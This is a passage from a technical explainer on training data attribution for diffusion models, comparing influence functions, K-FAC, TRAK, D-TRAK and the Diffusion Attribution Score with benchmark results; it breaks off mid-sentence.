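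Koh and Liang found a similar effect in a classifier that separates 1s from 7s. When they left out the inverse Hessian, every training image of a 7 appeared to help with a test image of a 7, and every training image of a 1 appeared to hurt. When they included it, many of the harmful images turned out to be 7s. They also compared two classifiers that separate dogs from fish. In the one based on pixel distances, training images farther from the test image had less influence. In the other, a deep network, influence was much less closely related to distance, and some of the training images that helped most with a picture of a fish showed dogs.

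Two simplifications reduce the formula to gradient similarity. The first replaces $H$ with the identity matrix, which treats the curvature as equal in all directions and leaves the dot product of the two gradients. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) notes this equivalence. The second divides the dot product by the lengths of both gradients, which gives their cosine. In the example, the cosine is 0.71 for both A and B, so gradient similarity cannot distinguish them.

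### Relative and renormalised influence

Koh and Liang point out that images with a high training loss tend to have large influence, because a high loss usually means a large gradient. A strange or mislabelled picture can therefore rank high for many unrelated queries. Two variants reduce this by dividing by a length. Writing $g_q$ and $g_i$ for the gradients on the query and on the training image, they are

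$$\text{relative influence} = \frac{g_q^\top H^{-1} g_i}{\|H^{-1}g_i\|} \qquad\qquad \text{renormalised influence} = \frac{g_q^\top H^{-1} g_i}{\|g_i\|}$$

Relative influence, which Barshan, Brunet and Dziugaite introduced in 2020, measures how much a training image affects the query per unit of parameter change. An image that changes the whole model scores low unless the change specifically affects the query. Renormalised influence corrects only for the size of the training gradient, so it keeps the effect of curvature. In the example, A and B both score 1 on relative influence, but 1.05 and 20 on renormalised influence.

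The original score estimates how much the output will change if an image is removed, so a sum of scores estimates the effect of removing several images. Both variants lose this property because the division puts each image's score on its own scale.

### Where the assumptions fail

The derivation assumes that the training loss is strictly convex, meaning that it curves upward in every direction and has a single minimum. A deep network's loss has many minima, and retraining with a new seed usually leads to a different one. Its curvature is also zero or negative in some directions. Zero curvature makes the inverse undefined, and nearly zero curvature makes it very large, so a small error in a gradient can dominate the score. Negative curvature reverses the sign of the predicted movement. *Sensitivity Analysis for Diffusion Models* (2025) cites evidence that influence functions in deep learning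 depend heavily on the network's settings. Its method bypasses the parameters and computes the effect of a training image directly on the values that the denoiser should output.

The derivation also assumes that training reaches a minimum, where the gradient is zero, but developers usually stop earlier. Koh and Liang tested influence functions on a small convolutional network, which scans an image with the same small filters everywhere, after 500,000 training steps had not brought it to a minimum. The correlation between predicted and actual changes was still 0.86 for the 100 most influential images. This was an easy test, though, because the network had only 2,616 parameters. They also continued training from the existing parameters after removing an image instead of starting again, which made the test easier by excluding most of the variation between seeds.

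Convexity may be a stronger assumption than the method needs. In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) start from unrolled differentiation, which tracks the effect of slightly lowering a training example's weight through every step of training. They prove that if training converges to a local minimum, under some further conditions, this effect approaches the influence function, except for a component in directions where the loss is perfectly flat. On a small regression task, the correlation between the two was about 90 percent late in training. The result helps explain why influence functions succeed in deep learning, but it offers little evidence about models whose developers stopped training early.

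The last assumption is that the change is small. Deleting one image out of 50,000 changes its weight by very little, but the error depends on how many other images constrain the same parameters. For image B, one of only five, the prediction fell short by a fifth. Deleting half of the training set, as the LDS requires, departs much further from the assumption.

### Influence functions for a diffusion model

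*Influence Functions for Scalable Data Attribution in Diffusion Models* (Mlodozeniec, Eschenhagen et al., 2025) works out each part of the influence function formula for diffusion models.

They first considered what to use as the output $f$. The natural choice is the log-probability that the model generates the query image, because a copyright owner might ask whether the picture would have been much less likely without her works. The gradient of this number is even harder to compute than the number itself, so they considered three substitutes: the diffusion loss on the query, the probability of the sequence of denoising steps that produced it, and the ELBO, a lower bound on the log-probability. The ELBO and the diffusion loss add up the same errors at the same timesteps but weight them differently.

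The Hessian was the main obstacle. Their network for CIFAR-10 has 38.3 million parameters, so the full matrix would have about 1.5 quadrillion entries and occupy nearly 6,000 terabytes. They replaced it with the generalised Gauss-Newton matrix,

$$G = \mathbb{E}_{x,t,\epsilon}\big[\,2\,J^\top J\,\big]$$

where $J$ holds the derivatives of the predicted noise with respect to the parameters, with one row per pixel value and one column per parameter. The exact Hessian contains a second term, in which the prediction errors multiply the second derivatives of the network. Dropping it guarantees that no direction has negative curvature. For a diffusion model the omission looks fairly harmless, because the dropped term averages to zero if the network's guess at each noised image equals the average of the noise that could have produced it.

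Computing $J$ would also take too long, since it has 3,072 rows even for a CIFAR-10 image. The program adds fresh random noise to the network's own prediction, treats the result as the target, and takes the gradient of the squared error. It then multiplies this gradient, as a column, by the same gradient as a row, and averages the products over many draws to get a matrix proportional to $G$. Earlier gradient methods for diffusion models, including TRAK, in effect average the same kind of product using the ordinary training gradients. Mlodozeniec and colleagues argue that this is a worse approximation, since it matches the Hessian only under a stricter condition.

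The matrix $G$ is still as large as the Hessian, and this is where Kronecker-factored approximate curvature, or K-FAC, comes in. K-FAC ignores interactions between layers and approximates the block for each layer $l$ by two small matrices:

$$G_l \approx A_l\otimes B_l \qquad\qquad (A_l\otimes B_l)^{-1} = A_l^{-1}\otimes B_l^{-1}$$

The matrix $A_l$ averages the products of the layer's inputs with one another, and $B_l$ does the same for the gradients at the layer's outputs. The Kronecker product $\otimes$ multiplies each entry of $A_l$ by the whole of $B_l$. A layer with 512 inputs and 512 outputs has 262,144 weights, so its block of $G$ has about 69 billion entries. K-FAC instead stores and inverts two 512-by-512 matrices, which have 524,288 entries in total. K-FAC assumes that a layer's inputs and its output gradients vary independently, which is exact for networks without nonlinearities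 and only roughly true otherwise.

EK-FAC corrects part of the resulting error. For each layer, K-FAC defines a set of directions and estimates the curvature along each as the product of an eigenvalue of $A_l$ and an eigenvalue of $B_l$. EK-FAC keeps these directions but measures the curvature along each as the average squared gradient in that direction. According to *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025), this improves the approximation while preserving K-FAC's efficiency. Mlodozeniec and colleagues call their method K-FAC influence but use EK-FAC in their experiments.

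Every gradient in the formula is an average over timesteps and noise, so it has to be estimated by sampling. The experiments used 250 random combinations of timestep and noise per image for CIFAR and 125 per image for ArtBench.

### Damping and compression

Directions with almost no curvature remain a problem even without negative values, so Mlodozeniec and colleagues add a small damping constant $\delta$ to the curvature in every direction, computing $(G+\delta I)^{-1}$ instead of $G^{-1}$. A large constant undoes the curvature correction. With $\delta=1$ in the two-parameter example, A scores $3/1.95 = 1.54$ and B scores $1/1.05 = 0.95$, which is the same misleading order that the plain product gives.

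The right constant is hard to find because comparing candidates requires an LDS benchmark, which means retraining hundreds of models. A developer with only one model can't tune it, so a method that works at any small value is much more useful than its best score alone would suggest.

The program computes and stores $G^{-1}g_q$ for all the queries, then goes through the training set once, taking the dot product of each training gradient with every stored vector. Mlodozeniec and colleagues compressed each entry of the stored vectors to eight bits, so that 200 queries took 7.7 gigabytes, and found almost no change in the rankings. A compression scheme from work on language models did much worse. It relies on a simple structure in each layer's gradient, and averaging over many timesteps and noise draws destroys that structure.

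The method still requires a lot of computation. On one high-end graphics processor, the CIFAR-10 run took 35 hours to compute the K-FAC matrices and almost six more for the training gradients, while TRAK needed a little over 15 hours in total. The K-FAC matrices only have to be computed once per model, however many queries follow. *DCS* (2026), a framework for detecting copyright infringement, still lists memory and computation among the drawbacks of approximate inverse Hessians.

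### Results

For each of the two CIFAR datasets, Mlodozeniec and colleagues trained 500 models, with five seeds on each of 100 random halves of the data. For ArtBench, they used the full 50,000 training images and 250 models. They trained the denoising part of the generator from scratch, whereas Zheng and colleagues had only fine-tuned Stable Diffusion. They also trained the CIFAR models for much longer than Zheng and colleagues, whose procedure left those models noticeably undertrained. The LDS values below are for predicting the diffusion loss and are given as percentages, averaged over 200 generated images.

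| Method | CIFAR-2 | CIFAR-10 | ArtBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP similarity | 5.3 | 2.7 | 5.2 |
| TRAK | 10.3 | 8.9 | 9.8 |
| D-TRAK | 20.9 | 15.4 | 13.8 |
| K-FAC influence | 26.7 | 22.6 | 16.9 |
| One retrained model per subset | 50.3 | 41.2 | 21.3 |

D-TRAK is a version of TRAK in which Zheng and colleagues replaced the diffusion loss with other functions that happened to score better. K-FAC influence beat D-TRAK on all three datasets using the original diffusion loss, though the margin on ArtBench is small given standard errors of about one point on each score. CLIP similarity did poorly on all three datasets.

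These figures use the best damping constant for each method. With default constants, K-FAC influence lost at most 2.2 points, while TRAK and D-TRAK fell to between 0.1 and 7.5 percent. For someone who cannot run a benchmark, this stability is a bigger advantage than the gap in the table.

The last row comes from training one more model on each subset and using its loss as the prediction. It looks like an upper limit, and on ArtBench K-FAC influence seems to come close to it. But a single retrained model has seed noise of its own, and a method that predicted the average over seeds could beat it. If $\lambda$ is again the ratio of seed variance to subset variance, the correlation between one model and the average of five others should be about

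$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{(1+\lambda)(1+\lambda/5)}}$$

Solving for $\lambda$ gives about 1.9 on CIFAR-2, 2.8 on CIFAR-10 and 7.7 on ArtBench. With these values, a perfect predictor could reach roughly 85, 80 and 63 percent, well above the scores in the last row. Correcting the K-FAC scores for the same noise gives about 31, 28 and 27 percent. This rough estimate suggests that the method works nearly as well on artworks as on small photographs, and that the low ArtBench score mostly reflects noisier training.

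Mlodozeniec and colleagues also varied the method's components. EK-FAC beat K-FAC in every configuration, while $G$ and the version built from ordinary training gradients performed only slightly differently when both used the same factorisation. Much of the advantage over TRAK therefore probably comes from the factorisation, which avoids projecting the gradients to fewer dimensions.

The removal test was less decisive. For each of five generated images, they deleted the top 2 or 10 percent of the training data, retrained, and measured how much the loss on that image rose. On CIFAR-2, deleting the top 10 percent by K-FAC influence raised the loss by 0.0044, compared with 0.0037 for D-TRAK and 0.0022 for random deletion. On CIFAR-10, the two methods tied at 10 percent, and D-TRAK was slightly ahead at 2 percent. With standard errors of around 0.0005 and only five generated images, the experiment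 cannot distinguish K-FAC influence from D-TRAK, although they write that K-FAC influence "consistently" picked more influential images.

### Errors in the predictions

Mlodozeniec and colleagues found that influence functions' predictions often had the wrong size and sign, errors that a rank correlation can hide. When they removed a random half of the data, the loss on a generated image almost always rose, but influence functions predicted a fall about as often as a rise.

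This probably follows from the derivation. At an optimum, the gradients of all the training images add up to zero, and so do their influence scores. When the data is split in half, the two halves' totals are therefore equal in size and opposite in sign, so a random half is equally likely to have a positive or a negative total. A first-order estimate also leaves out the harm from having less data, which is a second-order effect. Because the scores add up to zero, every query has some training images with negative scores, even when no image does noticeable damage. This makes the scores a weak basis for charging contributors for harmful images.

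Strangely, influence functions can predict changes in one quantity better when they use the gradient of another. To predict changes in the ELBO on CIFAR-2, the formula calls for the gradient of the ELBO, which gave an LDS of 13.6 percent. Using the gradient of the diffusion loss instead gave 27.1 percent. Part of this difference was traced to individual timesteps, where the gradient at a noisier timestep often predicted the change in loss at a cleaner one better than the cleaner timestep's own gradient did.

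Halving the weight of the chosen images instead of deleting them did not help, which suggests that the size of the change was not the cause. The noisier timesteps still gave the strongest correlations, but with the opposite sign, and the correct gradient failed completely for the 200 cleanest timesteps. This is a serious puzzle because a first-order method should do better when the change is smaller.

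Mlodozeniec and colleagues also observed that once the training set is large enough, the log-probability of a generated image hardly depends on which half of the data the model saw. For a generator trained on billions of pictures, removing images at random may therefore have almost no effect for any method to predict. This may not hold for removing a chosen set, such as everything by one painter. Mlodozeniec and colleagues conclude that influence functions are useful for exploring a model and curating its data, but that uses that need accurate numbers, such as copyright disputes, require better approximations and better substitutes for the log-probability.

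### More accurate inverses

One way to improve the approximation is to compute the inverse more accurately. *Better Hessians Matter* (2025) cautions that it is not obvious how much this helps, because influence functions may tolerate some errors in the curvature and be very sensitive to others. The experiments of Wang, Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the gain can be large. Their algorithm, ASTRA, looks for the vector $v$ that satisfies $(G+\delta I)\,v = g_q$, which is the product of the inverse and the query gradient. It repeats the step

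$$v \leftarrow v - \alpha\,(G_{\text{EK-FAC}}+\delta I)^{-1}\big[(\tilde G+\delta I)\,v - g_q\big]$$

The bracket measures how far the current $v$ is from a solution, using an estimate $\tilde G$ from a small batch of training examples. The EK-FAC inverse turns this error into a correction, and $\alpha$ sets the step size. Starting from $v=0$ with $\alpha=1$, the first step gives exactly the EK-FAC answer, and later steps remove the errors caused by EK-FAC's simplifying assumptions. ASTRA usually converged within 200 steps, while the older method, which doesn't use the EK-FAC inverse, can need thousands.

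On a convolutional classifier of CIFAR-10 images, ASTRA reached an LDS of 60 percent and EK-FAC reached 25 percent, both with averaging over several trained models. EK-FAC makes extra assumptions for convolutional layers, such as that errors at neighbouring positions are uncorrelated, and Wang, Nguyen and colleagues think this explains the gap. The denoising networks in diffusion models also contain many convolutional layers, so K-FAC influence may have the same weakness. ASTRA's published tests cover classifiers, regression and a language model, and are well worth repeating on a diffusion model. ASTRA's extra steps have to run separately for each query, which is practical for a few disputed pictures but not for everything a popular generator produces.

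Wang, Nguyen and colleagues also found that the LDS dropped sharply when they restricted the scores to directions of high curvature. Few training examples constrain the directions of low curvature, and a single example can move the model furthest along them. Heavy damping weakens the contribution of these low-curvature directions first, and stopping the iteration early has the same effect as extra damping.

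## TRAK and its variants for diffusion models

TRAK, short for "tracing with the randomly-projected after kernel", shrinks every gradient to a few thousand numbers and uses the full curvature matrix in that smaller space. K-FAC influence keeps all of a model's parameters but simplifies their curvature. Park and colleagues designed TRAK for classifiers, where it performed as well as a method that retrains thousands of models, and ran 100 to 1,000 times faster. Journey-TRAK, D-TRAK and the Diffusion Attribution Score adapt it to diffusion models.

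### The algorithm

For a diffusion model, TRAK runs as follows:

1. Compute the gradient of the diffusion loss on each training image, averaged over a chosen set of timesteps.
2. Multiply every gradient by the same random matrix $P$, whose entries are independent draws from a standard normal distribution. This gives a short list $\phi(x_i)=P^\top\nabla_\theta L(x_i;\theta)$ with $k$ entries.
3. Stack the short lists as the rows of a matrix $\Phi$, and compute the kernel matrix $\Phi^\top\Phi$, which has $k$ rows and $k$ columns.
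4. Add a constant $\lambda$ to each diagonal entry and invert the result.
5. Compute $\phi(q)$ for the query image in the same way, and score each training image:

$$\tau_i = \phi(q)^\top\left(\Phi^\top\Phi+\lambda I\right)^{-1}\phi(x_i)$$

6. Optionally, repeat all this with several models, each trained on a random subset of the data, and average the scores.

Close to the trained parameters, a network's output changes almost linearly with the parameters, so TRAK treats the network as a linear model whose inputs are the gradients. Statisticians have long had a good formula for the leave-one-out effect in such models, and step 5 is a simplified version of it.

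Park and colleagues average over several models to reduce the effect of the training seed, and train on subsets because this works better when images are duplicated.

The original version of TRAK, for classifiers, takes the gradient of $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$ instead of the loss, where $p$ is the probability that the classifier gives to the correct class. It then multiplies each training image's score by $1-p$, which measures the classifier's error on that image. For diffusion models, Zheng and colleagues used the diffusion loss both to compute the gradient and to set the multiplier, so the multiplier became 1 for every image and the error became part of the gradient.

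### Why random projection works

Throwing away more than 99.9 percent of a gradient's length sounds reckless, but the dot products between gradients survive. Write $p_j$ for column $j$ of $P$. For any two gradients $a$ and $b$,

$$\phi(a)\cdot\phi(b)=\sum_{j=1}^{k}(p_j\cdot a)(p_j\cdot b)$$

Multiplying out one term gives products $a_m b_n\,p_{jm}\,p_{jn}$. The random entries are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, so the products with $m\neq n$ average to zero and those with $m=n$ average to $a_m b_m$. Each term is therefore a noisy estimate of $a\cdot b$, and the sum averages to $k\,(a\cdot b)$. The factor $k$ is the same for every pair, so it makes no difference once $\lambda$ is scaled to match.

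Adding up more columns cancels more of the noise. For two unrelated gradients projected to $k$ dimensions, the typical error in the estimated cosine is $1/\sqrt{k}$, or 0.016 with 4,096 dimensions and 0.006 with 32,768. This error doesn't depend on the number of parameters, so a larger model doesn't need more dimensions to preserve its dot products equally well.

The savings are large. For the 35.7-million-parameter network, at four bytes per number, the storage comes to:

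| | Full gradients | 32,768 dimensions | 4,096 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| One image | 143 MB | 131 KB | 16 KB |
| CIFAR-2 (5,000 images) | 714 GB | 655 MB | 82 MB |
| CIFAR-10 (50,000 images) | 7.1 TB | 6.6 GB | 0.8 GB |
| Kernel matrix | 5,100 TB | 4.3 GB | 67 MB |
| Projection matrix $P$ | none | 4.7 TB | 585 GB |

The projection matrix is now the largest object, but a program doesn't have to store it because it can regenerate the random entries from a seed. Zheng and colleagues found that the LDS rose with $k$ and then levelled off, and they used 32,768 dimensions in their main experiments.

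### What the kernel does

The kernel matrix takes the place of the Hessian. Each training image adds $\phi(x_i)\phi(x_i)^\top$ to it, which raises the curvature in the direction of that image's gradient. Park and colleagues note that their classifier formula can also be derived from the influence function by replacing the Hessian with a Gauss-Newton matrix.

An algebraic identity gives the same scores in another form:

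$$(\tau_1,\ldots,\tau_N)=\kappa^\top(K+\lambda I)^{-1},\qquad \kappa_i=\phi(q)\cdot\phi(x_i),\quad K_{ij}=\phi(x_i)\cdot\phi(x_j)$$

Only dot products appear here, so a projection that preserves them is enough. The vector $\kappa$ holds the dot products between the query's gradient and each training image's gradient. The matrix $K$ measures how similar the training images are to one another, and its inverse downweights redundant ones.

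Suppose the lighthouse photographs have identical gradients of length 1, and the query's gradient has a dot product of 1 with each of them. If there are $m$ copies and no other image has a related gradient, each copy scores $1/(m+\lambda)$. With $\lambda=1$, a lone photograph scores 0.5 and each of twenty copies scores 0.048. With $\lambda=100$, the scores are 0.0099 and 0.0083, so the discount for copies almost disappears.

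The constant $\lambda$ can't be zero either, because CIFAR-2 has only 5,000 training images and a kernel matrix with 32,768 rows can't be inverted without adding something to its diagonal. Zheng and colleagues tried 27 values of $\lambda$ between 0.01 and 5 million, and reported each method's best LDS on the same benchmark they used to choose $\lambda$. This treats TRAK and D-TRAK equally but inflates both scores. Someone with a single model would have to choose $\lambda$ by looking at the top-ranked images, or build a smaller benchmark, as they suggest.

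A projection that roughly preserves dot products can still distort the ranking. *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (Tong, Zou and colleagues, 2026) analyses TRAK's approximations one at a time, comparing training examples identical to the query with examples unrelated to it. The linear approximation alone can cause errors as large as the influences it is meant to estimate. But identical examples still score much higher than unrelated ones, so TRAK can find the strongest influences without getting their exact order right.

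Projecting from $d$ parameters to $k$ dimensions weakens this separation, because the scores of identical examples shrink in proportion to $k/d$, while those of unrelated examples shrink only in proportion to $\sqrt{k/d}$. In a simulation with 200 parameters, Tong and colleagues divided the 5th percentile of the identical group's scores by the 95th percentile of the unrelated group's. A ratio below 1 means that some unrelated examples outrank identical ones. The ratio was 1.66 for the true influences, but fell to 1.42 with 150 projected dimensions, 0.89 with 50 and 0.42 with 20.

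These theorems require more training examples than parameters, so they don't apply directly to the CIFAR-10 diffusion model, which has 714 parameters per training image. Tong and colleagues give only a preliminary analysis of such models. The theorems are still a reason not to read much into small differences in rank.

### Journey-TRAK

Journey-TRAK, from Georgiev and colleagues, ranks the training images separately at each denoising step, because a finished image does not show when the model determined each of its features. At step $t$, it estimates how each training image affects the distribution of finished images that could still come from the partly denoised image $x_t$. This distribution covers everything the model can generate at the start and narrows to one image by the end.

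Georgiev and colleagues took a horse generated by a CIFAR-10 model, sampled many completions from different steps, and used a classifier to count the horses among them. The share of horses rose steeply between timesteps 650 and 500. The top-ranked training images began to show horses at around timestep 575, when the horse first appeared. The negatively scored horses mentioned earlier appeared only after timestep 500. A training image could help at an early step and hurt at a later one.

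This makes the method well suited to tracing where a particular feature came from, since a user can choose the few steps in which the feature forms, but less suited to scoring the finished image. Zheng and colleagues adapted it to score finished images by averaging its scores over 50 steps. On CIFAR-2, with 100 timesteps for the training gradients, the LDS was 12.2 percent, compared with 15.9 percent for TRAK. They had expected a low score because averaging lets positive and negative influences from different steps cancel, which discards the information the method was built to find.

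### The D-TRAK puzzle

Zheng and colleagues discovered by chance that TRAK predicts the diffusion loss better when it uses the gradient of something else. D-TRAK keeps the scoring formula but replaces the loss, for the query and the training images alike, with another function of the predicted noise. The main version uses its squared size:

$$L_{\text{square}}(x;\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{t,\epsilon}\left[\,\|\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)\|^2\,\right]$$

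This function omits the true noise, so its value doesn't depend on whether the prediction is right. Nothing in the theory of influence functions justifies using it. Every row of the table gives the LDS, in percent, for predicting the diffusion loss on generated CIFAR-2 images, with 4,096 projected dimensions.

| Function used for the gradients | 10 timesteps | 100 timesteps | 1,000 timesteps |
|---|---|---|---|
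| Diffusion loss (TRAK) | 5.14 | 12.05 | 15.46 |
| ELBO | 3.49 | 3.83 | 5.80 |
| Squared size of the predicted noise (D-TRAK) | 16.20 | 22.62 | 23.94 |
| Average of the predicted noise | 16.76 | 20.82 | 21.48 |
| Largest entry of the predicted noise | 3.99 | 8.11 | 15.94 |

Even the plain average of the predicted noise, which has no obvious meaning, outperforms the correct function by a clear margin. According to Zheng and colleagues, the original TRAK experiments on classifiers also gave worse results with the gradient of the loss, even when the loss was the quantity to be predicted. They mention a similar pattern in adversarial attacks, which alter an image slightly to fool a classifier. Attackers sometimes get better results with the gradient of a substitute function than with the gradient of the loss.

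To look more closely, they compared the two gradients. With $J$ again holding the derivatives of the predicted noise,

$$\nabla_\theta L=\mathbb{E}\big[2J^\top(\epsilon_\theta-\epsilon)\big]\qquad\qquad \nabla_\theta L_{\text{square}}=\mathbb{E}\big[2J^\top\epsilon_\theta\big]$$

TRAK and D-TRAK multiply the same derivatives by different weights. TRAK uses the prediction error, and D-TRAK uses the prediction itself. An experiment varied the weights as $\eta\,\epsilon_\theta-(1-\eta)\,\epsilon$, with $\eta$ from 0 to 1. Setting $\eta=1$ gives D-TRAK, and $\eta=0.5$ gives TRAK, apart from a factor that doesn't affect the ranking. The LDS was lowest at $\eta=0.5$, the theoretically correct choice, and rose toward both ends.

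Their guess is that the loss gradient preserves less of the information in $J$. A single pixel shows what this might mean. Suppose that the true noise is 1 in two random draws, and that the model predicts 0.9 in one draw and 1.1 in the other:

| $\eta$ | Weight when the model predicts 0.9 | Weight when the model predicts 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| 0.25 | −0.53 | −0.48 |
| 0.5 (TRAK) | −0.05 | 0.05 |
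| 0.75 | 0.43 | 0.58 |
| 1 (D-TRAK) | 0.90 | 1.10 |

When $\eta$ is away from 0.5, the two draws weight the pixel's derivatives almost equally, so averaging the draws preserves the derivatives. At $\eta=0.5$, the weights are tiny and have opposite signs, so the derivatives nearly cancel. The remainder is the true gradient of the loss, but estimating it accurately takes a great many draws. This would also explain why the curve rises on both sides.

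### The Diffusion Attribution Score

In *Diffusion Attribution Score*, Lin, Tao and colleagues (2024) offer a different explanation and a new method. They argue against comparing models by their diffusion loss, because it measures only how far a model's predictions are from the data, and two models can be equally far from the data in different directions. In their example, a model trained on cats and dogs generates a cat. If the developers delete every cat from the training data and retrain, the same seed will probably produce a dog, yet the loss on the two pictures may be the same. They argue that D-TRAK succeeds because it leaves out the true noise, which removes the data from the comparison.

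The Diffusion Attribution Score, or DAS, therefore compares the two models' predictions directly. The quantity it estimates for training image $i$ is

$$\mathbb{E}_{t,\epsilon}\left[\,\big\|\epsilon_\theta(q_t,t)-\epsilon_{\theta_{\setminus i}}(q_t,t)\big\|^2\,\right]$$

where $q_t$ is the noised query and $\theta_{\setminus i}$ are the parameters after retraining without image $i$. To avoid the retraining, Lin and colleagues approximate the change in the prediction as linear in the parameters, and approximate the new parameters by one step of Newton's method, which jumps to the minimum of a quadratic approximation to the loss. Write $g_i$ for the gradient of the predicted noise on image $i$, $G$ for the matrix of all these gradients, and $r_i$ for the prediction error. At one timestep the score is

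$$\tau_i=\left\|\frac{g_q^\top(G^\top G)^{-1}g_i\,r_i}{1-h_i}\right\|^2,\qquad h_i=g_i^\top(G^\top G)^{-1}g_i$$

In practice, they project the gradients, add $\lambda$ as TRAK does, and average over timesteps before applying the formula once.

$h_i$ measures how much image $i$ alone constrains the model in the direction of its own gradient. Influence functions underestimate the effect of rare images, and dividing by $1-h_i$ corrects this. For image B in the two-parameter example, $h$ is 0.2, so the predicted change of 0.200 is divided by 0.8 to give 0.250, which is exactly the change after retraining. Park and colleagues left this denominator out of TRAK because it made little difference in their tests.

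DAS also restores the original TRAK's use of gradients of the model's output in the kernel. The prediction error enters separately, as $1-p$ did for classifiers.

Because DAS squares the predicted change, its scores are never negative and cannot distinguish an image that helps the query from one that harms it. Adding the scores of a group of images can also mislead. If deleting one image would shift a prediction by 0.1 and deleting another would shift it by −0.1, the linear approximation predicts no change from deleting both, but their DAS scores of 0.01 each add up to 0.02. Lin and colleagues list the assumption that influences add up as a limitation of the method.

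They also criticise D-TRAK for reducing the whole predicted noise image to a single number. The criticism may apply to DAS as well. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, each with its own gradient, but the published formulas give each image only one gradient, with one entry per parameter, so that gradient must already combine the pixels in some way.

### Testing the explanations

To support their account, Lin and colleagues generated 60 images with a CIFAR-2 model, retrained it without 1,000 random training images, and generated again from the same seeds. The pixel distance within each pair had a correlation of 0.257 with the difference in loss and 0.485 with the difference in predicted noise. These figures are rough because there were only 60 pairs, but they suggest that predicted noise tracks visible changes better than the loss does.

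This is a good reason to want a different output, but it does not explain why the gradient of the loss predicts the loss itself so poorly. The LDS benchmark scores predictions of the loss, so the loss cannot be the wrong target there.

Two results from Zheng and colleagues also count against the account. At $\eta=0$, the weights consist entirely of the true noise, which Lin and colleagues blame for TRAK's errors, yet the LDS also rises as $\eta$ approaches 0. If D-TRAK worked because the squared size of the predicted noise is a better output, it should predict changes in that squared size, but its LDS for that task is close to zero.

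Lin and colleagues defend using the loss benchmark for DAS by arguing that changes in the loss and changes in the predicted noise rank the subsets identically. The two changes differ by a term that vanishes if the retrained model is a perfect denoiser on average. But an average over many images is weak evidence about a single query, and the two quantities behave quite differently in their own 60 pairs.

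The guess that information cancels out of the loss gradient is stronger because the published experiments can test its predictions. If noisy gradients weaken TRAK, using more timesteps should help it more than it helps D-TRAK. In the table above, going from 10 timesteps to 1,000 triples TRAK's score and raises D-TRAK's by about half. TRAK should also do better on a less thoroughly trained model, whose prediction errors are larger. Zheng and colleagues got TRAK's best scores from models saved partway through training, while D-TRAK's best scores came from the final model. On ArtBench-2, with 1,000 timesteps and the best saved model, TRAK roughly matched D-TRAK.

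Averaging over several models gives mixed evidence. These are the LDS values at 100 timesteps:

| | TRAK, 1 model | TRAK, 8 models | D-TRAK, 1 model | D-TRAK, 8 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-2 | 17.5 | 20.7 | 24.9 | 27.8 |
| ArtBench-2 | 21.3 | 26.5 | 25.7 | 27.2 |

On ArtBench-2 the gap almost disappears with eight models, as expected if noise caused it. On CIFAR-2 the gap stays at about seven points, so noise is probably not the only cause.

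K-FAC influence uses the gradient of the ordinary diffusion loss and still beat D-TRAK, so the loss gradient must contain enough information when a method handles the curvature differently. The problem may be the combination of noisy loss gradients with a projected kernel. Nobody seems to have tested this directly, for example by computing TRAK's scores without projection on a network small enough to allow it, so it is still only partly clear why D-TRAK works.

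### How well DAS performs

Lin and colleagues tested DAS on the five datasets that Zheng and colleagues used. The table shows the LDS in percent on generated images, with gradients computed over either 10 or 100 timesteps and projected to 32,768 dimensions.

| Dataset | TRAK (10 / 100) | D-TRAK (10 / 100) | DAS (10 / 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-2 | 5.8 / 15.9 | 18.8 / 25.7 | 20.9 / 30.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2.2 / 10.3 | 11.1 / 16.1 | 15.2 / 23.7 |
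| CelebA | 7.0 / 14.7 | 16.8 / 21.5 | 28.7 / 30.7 |
| ArtBench-2 | 7.8 / 20.0 | 24.2 / 26.5 | 30.8 / 32.3 |
| ArtBench-5 | 8.8 / 19.5 | 21.6 / 23.9 | 31.7 / 32.8 |

DAS scores highest on every dataset, and with 10 timesteps it beats D-TRAK with 100 on three of the five. Using 10 timesteps instead of 100 is nearly ten times faster, since gradient computations take up most of the running time. Even at its highest score, 32.8 percent, DAS correctly predicts which of two random subsets gives the higher loss only about 61 times in 100.

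The TRAK and D-TRAK figures in this comparison are identical to those published by Zheng and colleagues, who trained three models per subset. Lin and colleagues trained only one per subset for CIFAR-10 and CelebA, which makes the comparison on those datasets uneven. The extra seed noise should have lowered the scores for DAS, so its lead there is, if anything, understated.

In a removal test on 60 generated images, the 1,000 training images ranked highest by each method were deleted for each generated image. The median pixel distance on CIFAR-2 was 10.6 for DAS, 9.0 for D-TRAK and 5.9 for TRAK. On ArtBench-2, the median distances between compressed encodings were 204, 188 and 168. The three methods rank in the same order by LDS, though the margins between DAS and D-TRAK in the removal test are modest.

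It is unclear why DAS predicts the loss so well, since the argument behind it is weak. One reason may be that DAS sums squared effects, which might capture part of the second-order harm from having less data. First-order scores miss this harm. An easy check would be to square the D-TRAK scores and measure the LDS again.

Lin and colleagues also tried to speed up DAS on CIFAR-2. Taking gradients only from the second half of the network, which rebuilds the image at full size, lowered the LDS at 100 timesteps from 29.6 to 27.5 percent. Scoring only the 1,000 training images most similar to the query in CLIP, and giving the other 4,000 zero, lowered it to 23.3 percent. This second drop suggests that much of the influence DAS detects comes from images that don't particularly resemble the query.

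### Unequal timesteps

All these methods average gradients over timesteps, and gradients can be much larger at some noise levels than at others. A few timesteps may then dominate the average and therefore the ranking.

The choice of timesteps affects TRAK's accuracy. With 100 gradient computations per image on CIFAR-2, Zheng and colleagues measured an LDS of 16.1 percent when they spread the timesteps evenly from 1 to 1,000, and 9.0 percent when they used only the 100 least noisy. D-TRAK's scores barely changed, at 26.0 and 25.2 percent. Ten evenly spaced timesteps with ten noise draws each gave TRAK only 9.1 percent, so for TRAK, extra timesteps are a better use of computing time than extra draws.

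The poor results for the ELBO fit this pattern. Under one standard noise schedule, the ELBO weights an error at timestep 1 about 49 times as heavily as the same error at timestep 1,000, so it relies mostly on the clean timesteps, which give poor results with TRAK. Even when Zheng and colleagues were predicting the ELBO itself, its gradient did worse than the gradient of the diffusion loss, by 8.4 to 11.9 percent.

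A natural remedy is to rescale the gradients before averaging them. Lin and colleagues divide by the square root of the summed squares over all timesteps:

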